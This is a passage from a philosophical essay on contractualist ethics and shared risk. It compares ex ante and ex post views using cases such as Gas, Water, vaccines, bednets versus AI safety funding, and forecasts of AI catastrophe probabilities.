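Francis thinks that small risks of death are relevant to certain death. In his main example, a hundred Texans will certainly die unless we save them, while eight million New Yorkers share a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. Removing that risk would save 800 people in expectation. He first considers a lottery that will kill 800 of the New Yorkers, chosen at random. We can stop it only by letting one Californian die. Surely we should stop it. Francis infers that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death must be relevant to a certain death.

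He then appeals to the principle that the relevance of one person's claim cannot depend on whether we can also satisfy other people's claims. If so, each New Yorker's claim is still relevant when all eight million will live or die together. We may then add up their claims, and we should protect the New Yorkers. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research.

An ex post contractualist can agree that we should stop the lottery and still resist this conclusion. In the lottery, 800 places in the ranking have a full complaint against death, which is reason enough to stop it without supposing that a 1 in 10,000 risk is relevant to anything. Francis replies that this makes the strength of one person's claim depend on who else is in danger, which a theory that considers people one at a time should not allow. The ex post theorist has to answer that objection, but it applies to the whole method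 of ranking complaints, not just to its verdict on shared risks.

Francis also answers Curran's objection that, if we judged relevance before discounting, one islander's tiny risk would rule out a new flight path. On his view, a claim's power to stay relevant depends on how bad the harm would be, while its power to make other claims irrelevant depends on how bad the harm would be multiplied by its probability. The islander's claim therefore counts, but it is too weak to make the passengers' claims irrelevant.

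The drawback of Francis's view is that enough migraines can outweigh a death if nobody knows in advance who will die. He accepts this. He estimates that making in-flight entertainment systems causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year through air pollution, and doubts that we must therefore stop making them. But ex post theorists adopted their view largely to stop unidentified deaths from being outweighed in this way, so few of them will want to follow him.

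### The size of the change

Arthur's research reduces a risk that was tiny to begin with, and many people think the real risk from AI is much higher. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, replies that a higher risk makes little difference. She argues that the complaints are weak because the research changes the risk by so little, and that however great the danger, we can rarely make a large, predictable change to the far future, with exceptions such as leaving money in trust. She also grants that people who face a high risk are badly off in expectation, which might give extra weight to even a small improvement in their prospects.

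Her reply is convincing for events thousands of years away, but less so for a catastrophe that might happen in the next few decades, where laws and engineering decisions could conceivably make a large difference. Whether the complaints of people now alive are weak depends on how much a particular act would change their risk, and we cannot settle that by pointing out that the far future is unpredictable.

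A low initial risk limits how strong a complaint can be, because a risk can't be reduced below zero. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives the example of a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. An engineering project could remove the danger, saving 5,000 people in expectation. But each inhabitant's complaint is only 0.005, so a contractualist must spend the money on treating one dying patient instead. Curran admits that this is hard to accept, and tries to avoid it by judging whole programmes of disaster prevention together.

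Much larger changes in risk create much stronger complaints. If an act exposes everyone on Earth to a shared 1 percent risk of death, each person has a nontrivial complaint of 0.1, 20,000 times as strong as the complaints in Arthur's case. A 10 percent risk gives everyone a complaint of 1, as strong as a complaint against pneumonia.

They may still lose. Suppose a government could save Bob Johnson's leg only by exposing everyone, including Bob, to a 1 percent risk of extinction. Bob's complaint if the government refuses is 1.9 rather than 2, because he would share the risk. Everyone else's complaint if it goes ahead is 0.1. A contractualist who compares complaints strictly one at a time would have to let the government go ahead, although eighty million people would die in expectation. The complaints become equal only when the risk reaches 10 percent.

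Partial aggregation helps much more here than it helps Arthur. Few people would think you must accept a 1 percent chance of dying to save a stranger's leg, and almost nobody would think you must accept 10 percent. The complaints therefore pass the sacrifice test. Curran offers the test only as a necessary condition for relevance, so passing it doesn't prove that the complaints are relevant. If they are, eight billion of them easily outweigh Bob's. For a partial aggregationist, much depends on where, between one in a million and one in a hundred, a risk becomes large enough that people may refuse it.

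### What forecasters expect

There is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include a broader range of disasters. To use an estimate in a contractualist argument, we need to know exactly which outcomes it covers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The institute asked them how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill, within a five-year period, more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start. If AI progress is slow and AI remains just a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass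 the best humans at both mental and physical work, the median estimates are 5 percent and 10 percent.

Other surveys concern a broader outcome. In 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent. These figures are probably weak evidence of expert opinion, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and the wording differed slightly.

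The institute's question is easier to connect with complaints about death, because humanity could lose control of its future without anybody dying. Many people now alive will die of other causes before 2100, so the forecasts for 2050 are a better guide to the risk they face. Under the rapid-progress forecast of 5 percent, the strongest ranked complaint would be about 0.5, whether the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity or everyone. A randomly chosen person's complaint would be about 0.05 if it killed a tenth and 0.5 if it killed everyone.

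These are estimates of the total risk from everything people might do with AI, but a complaint against a particular act depends on the difference that act makes. The closest measure of such a difference in the institute's survey is the gap in estimated risk between slow and rapid progress, which is four percentage points by 2050. If governments could together move the world from the rapid scenario to the slow one, and this would reduce the risk by that much, somebody would have a complaint of about 0.4 against their refusal to do so. Very few donors could make a comparable difference.

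### Malaria nets and AI research

In *If contractualism, then AMF*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply the ex ante view to donors. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. They argue that a contractualist should normally help the world's poorest people before trying to prevent human extinction.

Fischer and his co-author begin with harms that are certain unless we intervene. As in the Transmitter Room, preventing a few grave harms takes priority over preventing any number of tiny ones. They then argue that, in the same way, removing a few large risks takes priority over removing many small ones. Suppose Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the others would prevent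 two expected deaths and helping Amy only half of one, but they think Amy's claim probably prevails because it is fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

The last step is the empirical claim that bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction reduces anybody's. Fischer and his co-author mention a common assumption that such work might reduce the risk of extinction by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. They concede that AI safety would come first if the risk to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it by enough. But they doubt that most people should believe these conditions hold, given how widely estimates of the risk vary.

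The argument is weaker here than in the case of Arthur's dying patients, because a donor who pays for bednets doesn't know whose life the nets will save. One reader, commenting on Rethink Priorities' post, estimated that a net reduces risk by about 0.3 percentage points for unusually vulnerable people, and by less on average. That gives a vulnerable person a claim of 0.03. If AI research reduced everyone's risk by a full 0.01 percentage points, each person's claim would be 0.001. The claim to a bednet is then at most thirty times as strong, whereas each of Arthur's patients had a complaint two million times as strong as its rivals. A donor who could reduce the AI risk by more than 0.3 percentage points would have to prefer the research.

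The same reader argued that contractualism does not even support funding bednets. Suppose Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her unless we spend a billion dollars on a cure. The same money would buy about 330 million bednets at roughly three dollars each. If we compare people's prospects one at a time, Mary's claim is far stronger than that of anyone who might receive a net, so we should cure her instead of buying the nets. Another reader imagined two missiles, only one of which we can shoot down. The first will certainly kill a man alone in a field, and the second will kill a thousand people chosen at random from large cities. On the ex ante view, we should save the man.

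Fischer replied that the post defends a conditional claim about what contractualism implies, not contractualism itself. He called the problem of unidentified victims "bad but not a dealbreaker", because our moral judgements conflict and every theory has serious faults. He also suggested comparing only the options a philanthropist takes seriously, which might exclude Mary's cure.

Fischer answered the objection about Mary more directly by accepting a third reader's suggestion that a risk of death is relevant to other deaths, perhaps however small the risk. Small chances of saving many people could then add up to more than a certainty of saving one. This would restore the case for bednets, but it could also reverse the argument against AI research. If a 0.3 percent reduction in someone's risk is relevant to Mary's death, we need a reason why a 0.01 percent reduction is not. Without such a reason,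 enough small reductions in the risk of extinction could outweigh the claims of people who need nets. Fischer could set a threshold between the two figures, but he would need a reason for it beyond preserving the original conclusion.

Ex post contractualism supports the nets more firmly. Malaria deaths are largely independent, so on the reader's figure of 0.3 percent, 330 million nets would almost certainly save more than 980,000 people. There would then be hundreds of thousands of nearly full complaints, which can outnumber Mary's if we treat them as equal to hers. Similarly, the second missile is certain to kill a thousand people, so a thousand places have full complaints against the man's one. An ex post contractualist can therefore explain why unidentified malaria victims matter as much as Mary, while giving very little weight to a tiny reduction in a shared risk of extinction.

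### Imposing a risk

Arthur only declines to reduce an AI risk that he did not create, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system exposes other people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. If the strength of a complaint depends only on how much worse off a choice leaves someone, the two cases are alike, since an extra 1 percent risk of death produces a complaint of 0.1 in both.

Most people think causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one, and Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about causing small harms to many people in order to save one. Contractualism can accommodate this view because Scanlon lets people object on grounds "tied to the well-being, claims, or status of individuals". Someone could therefore object to others gambling with their life, as well as to the size of the risk.

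Treating imposed risks as worse than risks we fail to reduce would not rule out imposing very small ones. Francis cites a figure of about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. Some of the victims are pedestrians, yet it is permissible to drive a person with a broken finger to hospital. To outweigh the loss of Bob's leg, a complaint about an imposed five-in-ten-million risk would need 400,000 times the weight its size alone would give it. For an imposed 1 percent risk, the factor is only about twenty. The difference between imposing a risk and failing to reduce it could conceivably justify a factor of twenty, but hardly one of 400,000.

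The people who would have benefited from a risky system may also have weaker complaints against a company that refrains from building it than Arthur's ten dying patients have against him. If they lose only a slightly better product for a few months, each of their complaints may well be weaker than 0.1. If so, the company isn't permitted to impose a 1 percent risk on everyone for their sake, and Arthur's case doesn't support doing so.

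But suppose the system would cure a patient who will otherwise die. At a 40 percent risk of extinction, the patient has a complaint of 6 if the company holds back, because the system has a 60 percent chance of saving them without killing everyone. Everyone else has a complaint of 4 if it goes ahead. Unless imposing a risk counts for more than failing to save someone, a strict comparison of individuals favours the patient.

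### How closely are people's fates linked?

Curran describes the outcome of an AI catastrophe as "binary, or at least close to it". Extinction is exactly binary, but the catastrophe in the institute's survey could leave almost nine-tenths of humanity alive. For a given individual risk, the strongest ranked complaint gets stronger as the share of people killed gets smaller. We might therefore expect Arthur's research to look better if most people would survive the catastrophe.

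The research looks slightly better if the risks are imperfectly correlated, but Curran's verdict still holds. Suppose the catastrophe would kill ten million of the hundred million people, chosen at random. To save the same fifty lives in expectation, the research must reduce the probability of catastrophe by five in a million. The strongest complaint in favour of the research is then ten times as strong as before, but each patient's complaint is still about 200,000 times as strong as that.

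The figures come closer only for much smaller disasters. If research makes a disaster that would kill 500 people ten percentage points less likely, it also saves 50 lives in expectation, and the strongest complaint in its favour is 1. If the disaster would kill 100 people and the research makes it fifty percentage points less likely, the strongest complaint is 5.

Forecasters think disasters on this scale are much more likely than a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 70 percent, and members of the public gave it 35 percent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure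 or cyberattacks.

The 62 percent figure is the probability of a costly event, which might kill nobody. But if the chance of a fatal event is close to that, the worst-off person has a complaint of about 6, compared with 0.5 for the global catastrophe in the rapid-progress scenario. An ex post contractualist who goes by the strongest complaint would therefore give priority to the smaller disaster. The two may also be connected, since some of the institute's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

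Many separate accidents create even stronger complaints. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of killing one patient. The expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 23,000, so the worst-off patient has an almost full complaint. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same system, which has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill one patient in every hospital. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but the strongest complaint falls from almost 10 to 0.1, where 10 is a full complaint. On the ex post view, the hospitals could justify their practice more easily if they all bought the same system, even though no patient would be safer.

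## Does it matter whether single acts or general principles are judged?

When all the hospitals buy the same AI system once, the worst-off patient has a complaint of only 0.1. Suppose instead that they replace the system every year, and each new one has its own 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that a flawed system kills patients within fifty years is about 40 percent, and the complaint rises to about 4. The verdict may therefore depend on whether we judge each purchase or the practice of buying systems this way.

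Scanlon's definition of wrongness supports judging general principles rather than single acts. It refers to "principles for the general regulation of behavior" that no one could reasonably reject (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). Suikkanen explains that such a principle guides conduct across a range of cases. To assess it, we have to consider what would happen if everyone adopted it, including the precautions people would take because they expected others to follow it. This view is called principle contractualism or rule contractualism. Under act contractualism, which Hanoch Sheinman and others have more recently distinguished from it, we ask directly whether anyone could reasonably reject the act.

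### How shared risks accumulate

If n independent acts each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to 39.5 percent over fifty years, and twenty projects with a risk of 0.5 percent each have a combined risk of 9.5 percent.

In a version of Gas, the government can save one Floridian's leg each year, a different person's every time, but only by releasing a gas with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in California. In any one year, each Californian has a complaint of 0.1 against the release, and the Floridian has a complaint of 2 against holding back. Someone who compares complaints strictly in pairs must permit the release. But a principle that permits it every year for fifty years gives the worst-off Californian a complaint of 3.95, while forbidding it gives each of fifty Floridians a complaint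 of 2, which they cannot combine. The principle therefore fails, even though each release it permits would pass if judged on its own. A principle permitting annual releases first fails when it covers twenty-three years, because the Californian's complaint then exceeds 2.

This happens because contractualists don't add up different people's burdens but, as Suikkanen notes, Scanlon does let one person add up all the burdens a principle places on them. Every release endangers the same Californians, while each Floridian has only one leg at stake. Benefits can accumulate in the same way. If twenty risky projects would each improve everyone's health, we have to weigh the 9.5 percent risk against all twenty improvements. Accumulation makes the most difference when the same people bear the risk each time and different people get the benefits.

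Whether single acts or general principles are judged makes little difference when the risks are tiny. In the original Gas case, where the chance of disaster is one in forty million, the government would have to release the gas nearly nine million times before the worst-off Californian's complaint exceeded 2.

The formula also assumes that the acts are independent. Suppose instead that all twenty projects use the same design, which has a 0.5 percent chance of being deadly. Either every project would cause the catastrophe or none would, so the total risk stays at 0.5 percent, and the other nineteen projects add nothing to the risk created by the first. To apply the principle reading, we need to know how correlated the acts are, as well as how correlated people's fates are.

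The people exposed also change over fifty years. Someone who dies of old age after ten years has faced a risk of 9.6 percent, and a child born in the fortieth year faces only the last ten years of the policy. An ex ante complaint therefore depends on how much of the period a person lives through, but in an ex post ranking the worst-off person is a victim no matter when the catastrophe comes. In the table, the risk is 1 percent a year, nobody lives longer than eighty years, and every death counts as a loss of 10 whatever the victim's age.

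| Years the principle is in force | Chance of a catastrophe | Strongest ex post complaint | Strongest ex ante complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 8.7 | 5.5 |

The two versions of contractualism agree about a single shared risk, but they come apart again when a practice outlasts a human life, because people who live at different times do not share one fate. (If a catastrophe kills everyone in the sixtieth year, the people who would have been born later never exist. They have no complaint, and the figures do not include them.)

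### Counties and states

Risks can also accumulate across authorities, as they do in Steuwer's Water case, where the ex post view may let each county release a chemical to save its residents' little fingers but forbid the state to do the same. The worst-off person's complaint is about 0.11 in Santa Barbara County and 6.3 in the whole state. California has as many people as eighty-nine counties of that size, and eighty-nine independent chances of 1.1 percent come to 63 percent. (Steuwer has the larger counties divide the decision among smaller authorities.)

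Steuwer takes this further by asking who is wronged. If an unjustifiable risk wrongs somebody, the state wrongs a person by releasing the chemical, but the counties wrong nobody. Someone therefore seems to gain a complaint because the state acts rather than the counties, although everyone drinks the same water at the same risk either way.

Principle contractualism removes the inconsistency. County officials who release the chemical are acting on a principle that permits any authority in their position to do so. If all of them follow that principle, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 6.3, so the counties may not release the chemical either. Steuwer would still think this answer is wrong, because every Californian would rather take the gamble than lose a finger.

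However, the principle also applies outside the state. Other places may have similar pollutants, now or later, and the more of them we count, the closer the strongest complaint comes to 10. Fried thinks such reasoning would forbid nearly all useful activity, and concludes that non-aggregative principles work only for "oddball cases at the margins of social life".

The familiar objection that the ex post view would ground every aeroplane relies on judging flying as a practice. In Endörfer's version, ten million people live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris, so somebody will almost certainly be hurt. But if the ten expected injuries came from a hundred million flights, each flight would have only a one in ten million chance of hurting anyone. An ex post theorist who discounted complaints and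 judged flights one at a time could permit all of them. The charge that the ex post view is too tolerant of Gas, by contrast, comes from judging a single release. An ex post theorist should be able to answer both objections on the same reading.

If a single flaw in the chemical would kill everyone who drinks it, the puzzle disappears, because the strongest complaint is the same in the county and the state. Steuwer does not discuss this version of Water, but the result follows from his definitions.

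This holds only if all the counties share the same flaw. If each county mixed its own batch, with a separate 1 percent chance of poisoning all its residents, the strongest complaint would be 0.1 for one county and 5.9 for the state. The puzzle would return, even though everyone within a county would live or die together.

### Judging one step at a time

Ex ante contractualists already have a reason to judge the separate acts in a policy. They need a reason to reject Scanlon's rule that drafts people into medical experiments, and Frick's Decomposition Test provides one. As Suikkanen explains it, a policy that involves several voluntary actions is acceptable only if each action is justifiable to each person when it is performed. The rule fails because, once people have been drafted, nobody can justify the experiments to them.

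Steuwer applies the Decomposition Test to a story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have had to fly those missions. Judged before the draw, the plan would have doubled every pilot's chance of survival, but the base rejected it. The test supports that decision, because the commanders would have had to send the pilots who lost the draw to certain death.

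A policy must pass the test at every step, but this is only a necessary condition, so we can judge each gamble separately and still add up the risks. For example, each annual release of gas passes when weighed against a lost leg, but we can still object to the series.

The Decomposition Test is also poorly suited to detecting what is wrong with shared gambles. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) contains a contrasting case, a lottery whose first stage decides whether anyone will be executed and whose second stage decides who. The odds at the first stage are heavily against an execution, and by luck the lottery has never reached the second. The test would presumably condemn it anyway, because the policy includes killing a person whom the lottery has picked out. The gas case has no such step, since the outcome depends only on chemistry once the government has released the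 gas.

Frick would need the converse principle to block accumulation. This principle holds that a policy is justifiable if each of its steps is. His argument for the risky vaccine may seem to apply it. As Rüger describes it, Frick breaks the choice into a million separate gambles, each in one child's interest, and concludes that the government may take them all. Steuwer similarly argues that if we may impose each of several unconnected risks on its own, we may impose them all at once.

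These arguments combine different people's gambles. Vaccinating a second child leaves the first child's risk at 1 in 1,000, but a second release of gas raises the risk to the same Californians from 1 percent to almost 2 percent. An ex ante contractualist cares about each person's prospects, which become much worse over fifty years. The reasoning for combining risks across people does not justify combining them across time.

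A defender of the step-by-step approach could reply that past risks are over. By the thirtieth year, the Californians have survived twenty-nine releases, and the next one still exposes them to only a 1 percent chance of death. This is true, and it may settle what an official who controls only that year's release should do. But the defender could give the same reply every year. A government that relied on it could impose a 40 percent risk without ever having to justify more than 1 percent, and the people who will live under the policy can fairly ask it to justify the whole risk.

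### Drivers and regulators

Requiring everyone to consider the whole pattern their acts belong to may seem too demanding. For James, who defends the ex ante view, the demand depends on what each agent can know. A driver who obeys the traffic rules may ignore the small chance of killing somebody on a trip to the store. An authority that sets those rules can see the effect of thousands of trips and may have to take it into account. Principles for drivers and regulators can therefore treat the same risk differently. James also credits Reibetanz with explaining how to restate Scanlon's limits on aggregation in terms of prospects, by considering each person's chances over time under a principle.

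This division of labour suits the twenty projects. To keep the combined risk of catastrophe below 1 percent, a regulator would have to hold each project to about 0.05 percent, a tenth of the original figure. For a practice repeated every year for fifty years, the limit would be about 0.02 percent a year. The companies have a weaker claim to the driver's excuse, since a company usually knows what its competitors are building.

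James has since developed the idea for whole societies. In the summary of his talk *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk*, James (2015) holds that imposing a risk of financial collapse or ecological calamity can be unjust even if the harm never comes and nobody in particular is to blame. He bases this on responsibilities of "Collective Due Care", which he argues rule out deciding purely by total costs and benefits and require a kind of precaution in public choice. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) describes systemic risks as the product of many interconnected acts, none of them wrong and each a negligible cause. It presents James's standard as requiring society to take the precautions reasonably available to give each person exposed a favourable balance of expectations.

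That is an ex ante standard, because it looks at each person's prospects. An ex post theorist can still accept the point about regulators, because it concerns who must consider the pattern and leaves open how to measure complaints. On Suikkanen's mixed view, people can also object after the event to risks that never led to harm. He borrows an example from James Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire. Smith can still complain that he was put in danger. On this view, everyone who lived through fifty years of shared gambles would have a complaint even if the catastrophe never happened.

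### Can a good principle permit an unjustifiable act?

Zameska faces the opposite objection, that his argument works only for single acts. He holds that we should destroy a box that may be empty rather than fire a possibly loaded revolver at an actual person. A critic could reply that contractualists should compare general rules, such as always destroying the box or tossing a coin each time. Both rules lead to the same number of deaths in the long run, so nobody has a stronger reason to reject one than the other.

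Zameska grants for the sake of argument that tossing a coin and destroying the box are equally justifiable as rules. But he argues that tossing a coin sometimes leads people to shoot when the box is empty, which they cannot justify to the person they shoot at. (He puts this at about one case in six, but with a fair coin it would be five in twelve.) Destroying the box is justifiable in every case, so that rule is sometimes better and never worse. He draws on Sheinman's charge that principle contractualists engage in "principle worship" if they stick to a principle when the act it requires is not justifiable. Zameska says his conclusion still holds for act contractualism if this reply fails.

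A strict principle contractualist need not accept the reply, because the reply gives independent weight to whether single acts are justifiable. Zameska also argues that people who face the revolver could reject the coin-tossing rule, since it makes them bear risks for the sake of someone who may not exist. But his argument is much more convincing for acts than for rules, because a general rule covers many boxes. Among twenty-five of them, the chance that at least one holds a person is about 99 percent, so when we judge the rule, we can be almost sure that someone occupies the standpoint that might have been empty in the single case.

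### What remains of the leniency

Principle contractualism is the better interpretation of Scanlon's theory. His definition of wrongness refers to principles for general use, and a principle in his sense covers what anyone may do under certain conditions, so it cannot apply only to one government on one occasion. Sheinman's objection may be a reason to prefer act contractualism, but accepting that view would mean revising Scanlon's theory.

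On this reading, an ex post theorist who discounts complaints by their improbability is less lenient towards repeated shared risks, because the strongest complaint grows with each repetition. How much less lenient depends on the form of discounting. Endörfer proposes that harm becomes foreseeable when each of n people has a risk of roughly 1/n, which he treats as equivalent to a probability near 1 that somebody is harmed. These conditions are not equivalent, because Guns and Gas both meet the first, but the chance of a death is 63 percent in Guns and one in forty million in Gas. If we require a 95 percent chance that somebody dies, a shared risk of 1 percent a year must be repeated for about 300 years before the harm counts as foreseeable.

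Principles can also include conditions that make a risky practice easier to accept. Endörfer argues that the ex post view is less prohibitive than its critics suppose, partly because it can require compensation for the harm that victims actually suffer. Such a requirement might make aviation permissible, but it cannot help to justify a risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive the compensation.

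One-off gambles are a harder case for the principle reading. If the conditions for a dangerous act will arise only once, the principle that permits it adds no further risks to the first. Even when acts are repeated, the principle may limit their number. In the Florida case, a principle that permits the first twenty-two releases and forbids the rest leaves the worst-off Californian with a complaint of 1.98, just below the complaint of 2 from a person who loses a leg. Yet that principle exposes the whole state to a shared risk of almost 20 percent, or nearly eight million expected deaths, to save twenty-two legs. If the Californians' risks were independent, the worst-off person would have a full complaint of 10 against the first release.

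## Is tolerance of shared risk a flaw or the right result?

A one-off shared gamble is easiest to defend when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. This is true of the single batch of vaccine, which will almost certainly work for every child but has a small chance of working for none. On Rüger's scale, the batch has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1, which leaves each child with a paralysed leg.

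If the single batch works, every child does better than under Vaccine 1, and if it fails, every child does worse, so no child benefits from a policy that makes another worse off. Under Vaccine 2, by contrast, about 999,000 children keep the use of both legs and about 1,000 others die because of the same policy. With the single batch, each child faces a trade-off within their own life, between a small risk of death and the certain loss of the use of a leg, and parents often make such choices for their children.

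An ex post theorist who permits the batch and forbids Vaccine 2 treats the batch more leniently, though both have 1,000 expected deaths. But this leniency follows the distinction contractualists have always drawn between imposing a burden on someone for their own sake and imposing it for the sake of others.

### Deciding for one child at a time

Frick defends even Vaccine 2 with an argument that starts from a single child. Rüger, who finds the argument seductive but rejects it, calls the child Ann. If Ann were the only child at risk, we would compare 9.99 with 8 and choose Vaccine 2 for her sake. Suppose a second child is in exactly the same position, and we can give him the vaccine at no extra cost. His interests don't compete with Ann's, so what was right for her alone should be right for both. We can keep adding children until there are a million and still tell each of them that we did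 what was best for them, given what we knew.

In another of Frick's arguments, as Suikkanen reports it, a child called Clara is the only one to take Vaccine 2, and she dies. She has no complaint, because the vaccine was a sensible choice for her. On the ex post view, a child who dies when a million take the vaccine does have a complaint, though the only difference is that somebody in the larger group was bound to die. Frick finds it odd that this should strengthen the complaint, and he suspects ex post theorists of combining complaints across possible worlds.

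Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that consent based on ignorance cannot justify such a gamble. In their example, a stranger called Teresa chooses between two medicines for Adam and Bill, two children who are going blind. The safe medicine would leave each boy with a considerable impairment, worth 0.8 to him. The risky one would give one boy full sight, worth 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to be the lucky one, so each has an expected value of 0.825. They assume that if Teresa knew which boy would lose, she ought to choose the safe medicine, because that boy's loss would matter more than the other's gain.

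Teresa might tell each boy that a guardian concerned only with his interests would have accepted the gamble, but the guardian would have done so only because he didn't know how it would turn out. If both guardians knew, one would object, and Teresa would side with him whichever boy he represented. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that if we know we would rank two options the same way whatever the missing information turned out to be, we should already rank them that way. Teresa should therefore give the safe medicine, even though the risky one offers both boys better prospects.

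Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this reasoning to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force recommended against them because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have considerably helped some of the women who would otherwise end up worst off, those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that officials responsible for the fair distribution of health should not treat each woman's prospects as decisive.

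The same reply counts against Vaccine 2, because if every child had a fully informed guardian, some of the guardians would almost certainly refuse it. (Like Rüger's dominance principle, this one needs a small adjustment to cover the negligible chance that every child survives.)

### When everyone wins or loses together

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument implies nothing about choices that affect only one person or choices where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. The boys' outcomes would be perfectly correlated if the risky medicine would either work for both or leave both with the severe impairment.

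| How the risky medicine turns out | Adam | Bill | What Teresa would choose if she knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fates: Adam is lucky | 1 | 0.65 | Safe medicine |
| Separate fates: Bill is lucky | 0.65 | 1 | Safe medicine |
| Shared fate: it works | 1 | 1 | Risky medicine |
| Shared fate: it fails | 0.65 | 0.65 | Safe medicine |

When the boys share one fate, fully informed guardians would always agree, but Teresa doesn't know which medicine they would choose. Her own choice would depend on the information she lacks, so she can't work out what she would do if she had it. The boys' prospects, 0.825 against 0.8, then seem to be her best guide.

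The same is true of the single batch of vaccine. Frick's puzzle about Clara also disappears, because nobody was certain to die. A child who dies when the batch fails is in the same position as Clara, and ex ante and ex post theorists can agree about the strength of both children's complaints.

Alec Walen draws a similar line. As Rüger describes it, Walen judges an act by people's prospects when their interests don't conflict beforehand, and by outcomes when they do. Walen's reason is that people can waive their later complaints, as patients do when they consent to an operation. Rüger objects that this would permit Vaccine 2, even though we know that some children will die and we would choose differently if we knew which ones. That objection doesn't apply to the single batch, so even Rüger could accept Walen's verdict there.

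### Benefits for a few people

The defence fails when people bear a risk without sharing in the benefit. Suppose a new technology would cure ten thousand people of a painful condition that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth.

| | Without the technology | Expected with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 10,000 patients | 9 | 9.99 | +0.99 |
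| Everyone else | 10 | 9.99 | −0.01 |

A patient might sensibly take this gamble, but nobody else has any reason to, because they will either die or be no better off. A guardian would never prefer the technology for them, whether fully informed or not. Yet if we compare complaints one at a time, each patient's complaint of 0.99 against withholding the technology outweighs any other person's complaint of 0.01 against using it. The technology is therefore permissible, even with eight million expected deaths. This verdict depends entirely on the ban on aggregation, and the argument from the single child doesn't support it.

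The patients also could not compensate everyone else. Their gains total 9,900. Even if they could share this equally among eight billion people, each person would get about 0.0000012, roughly 1/8,000 of what would make up for a loss of 0.01.

However, accepting shared risks only when everyone benefits would be too strict. Steuwer imagines a vaccine that would spare all Californians a two-month limp but expose each of them to a one in four million risk of death, or ten expected deaths in total. He thinks the government may use it, even if it would do nothing for a small group of people whom nobody could identify.

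Steuwer compares this vaccine with a version of Wheel in which ten balls fall and kill ten Californians. Many people would accept ten expected deaths to prevent the limps, and would sacrifice Bob's leg to prevent ten deaths. But they would also save Bob's leg rather than prevent everyone's temporary limp, so their preferences are circular. One explanation is that ten deaths are easier to justify when everyone stood to gain from the gamble. Steuwer doubts this, because most of the large-scale risks we accept have widespread but not universal benefits. He would break the circle by letting the government spin the wheel to save Bob's leg.

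His doubt seems right about vaccines, but it doesn't help justify the technology in the table, which benefits about one person in 800,000. A defender of shared gambles needs an account of how widespread the benefits must be, and the argument from the single child doesn't provide one.

### One miner's certain death

We may also have to choose between reducing a shared risk and preventing a near-certain loss to one person. In a case of Frick's, which Suikkanen quotes, a collapsed shaft has trapped a miner called Gareth, who is virtually certain to die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, saving two lives in expectation by reducing each one's risk of dying in a future accident from 3 percent to 1 percent.

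Gareth has a complaint of almost 10 if we choose prevention. Each of the other miners has an ex ante complaint of 0.2 if we choose rescue. The ex post complaints depend on whether the risks are independent or whether a single collapse would kill all the other miners.

| Other miners | Expected lives saved | Strongest ex post complaint, independent risks | Strongest ex post complaint, single collapse |
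|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Almost 10 | 0.2 |

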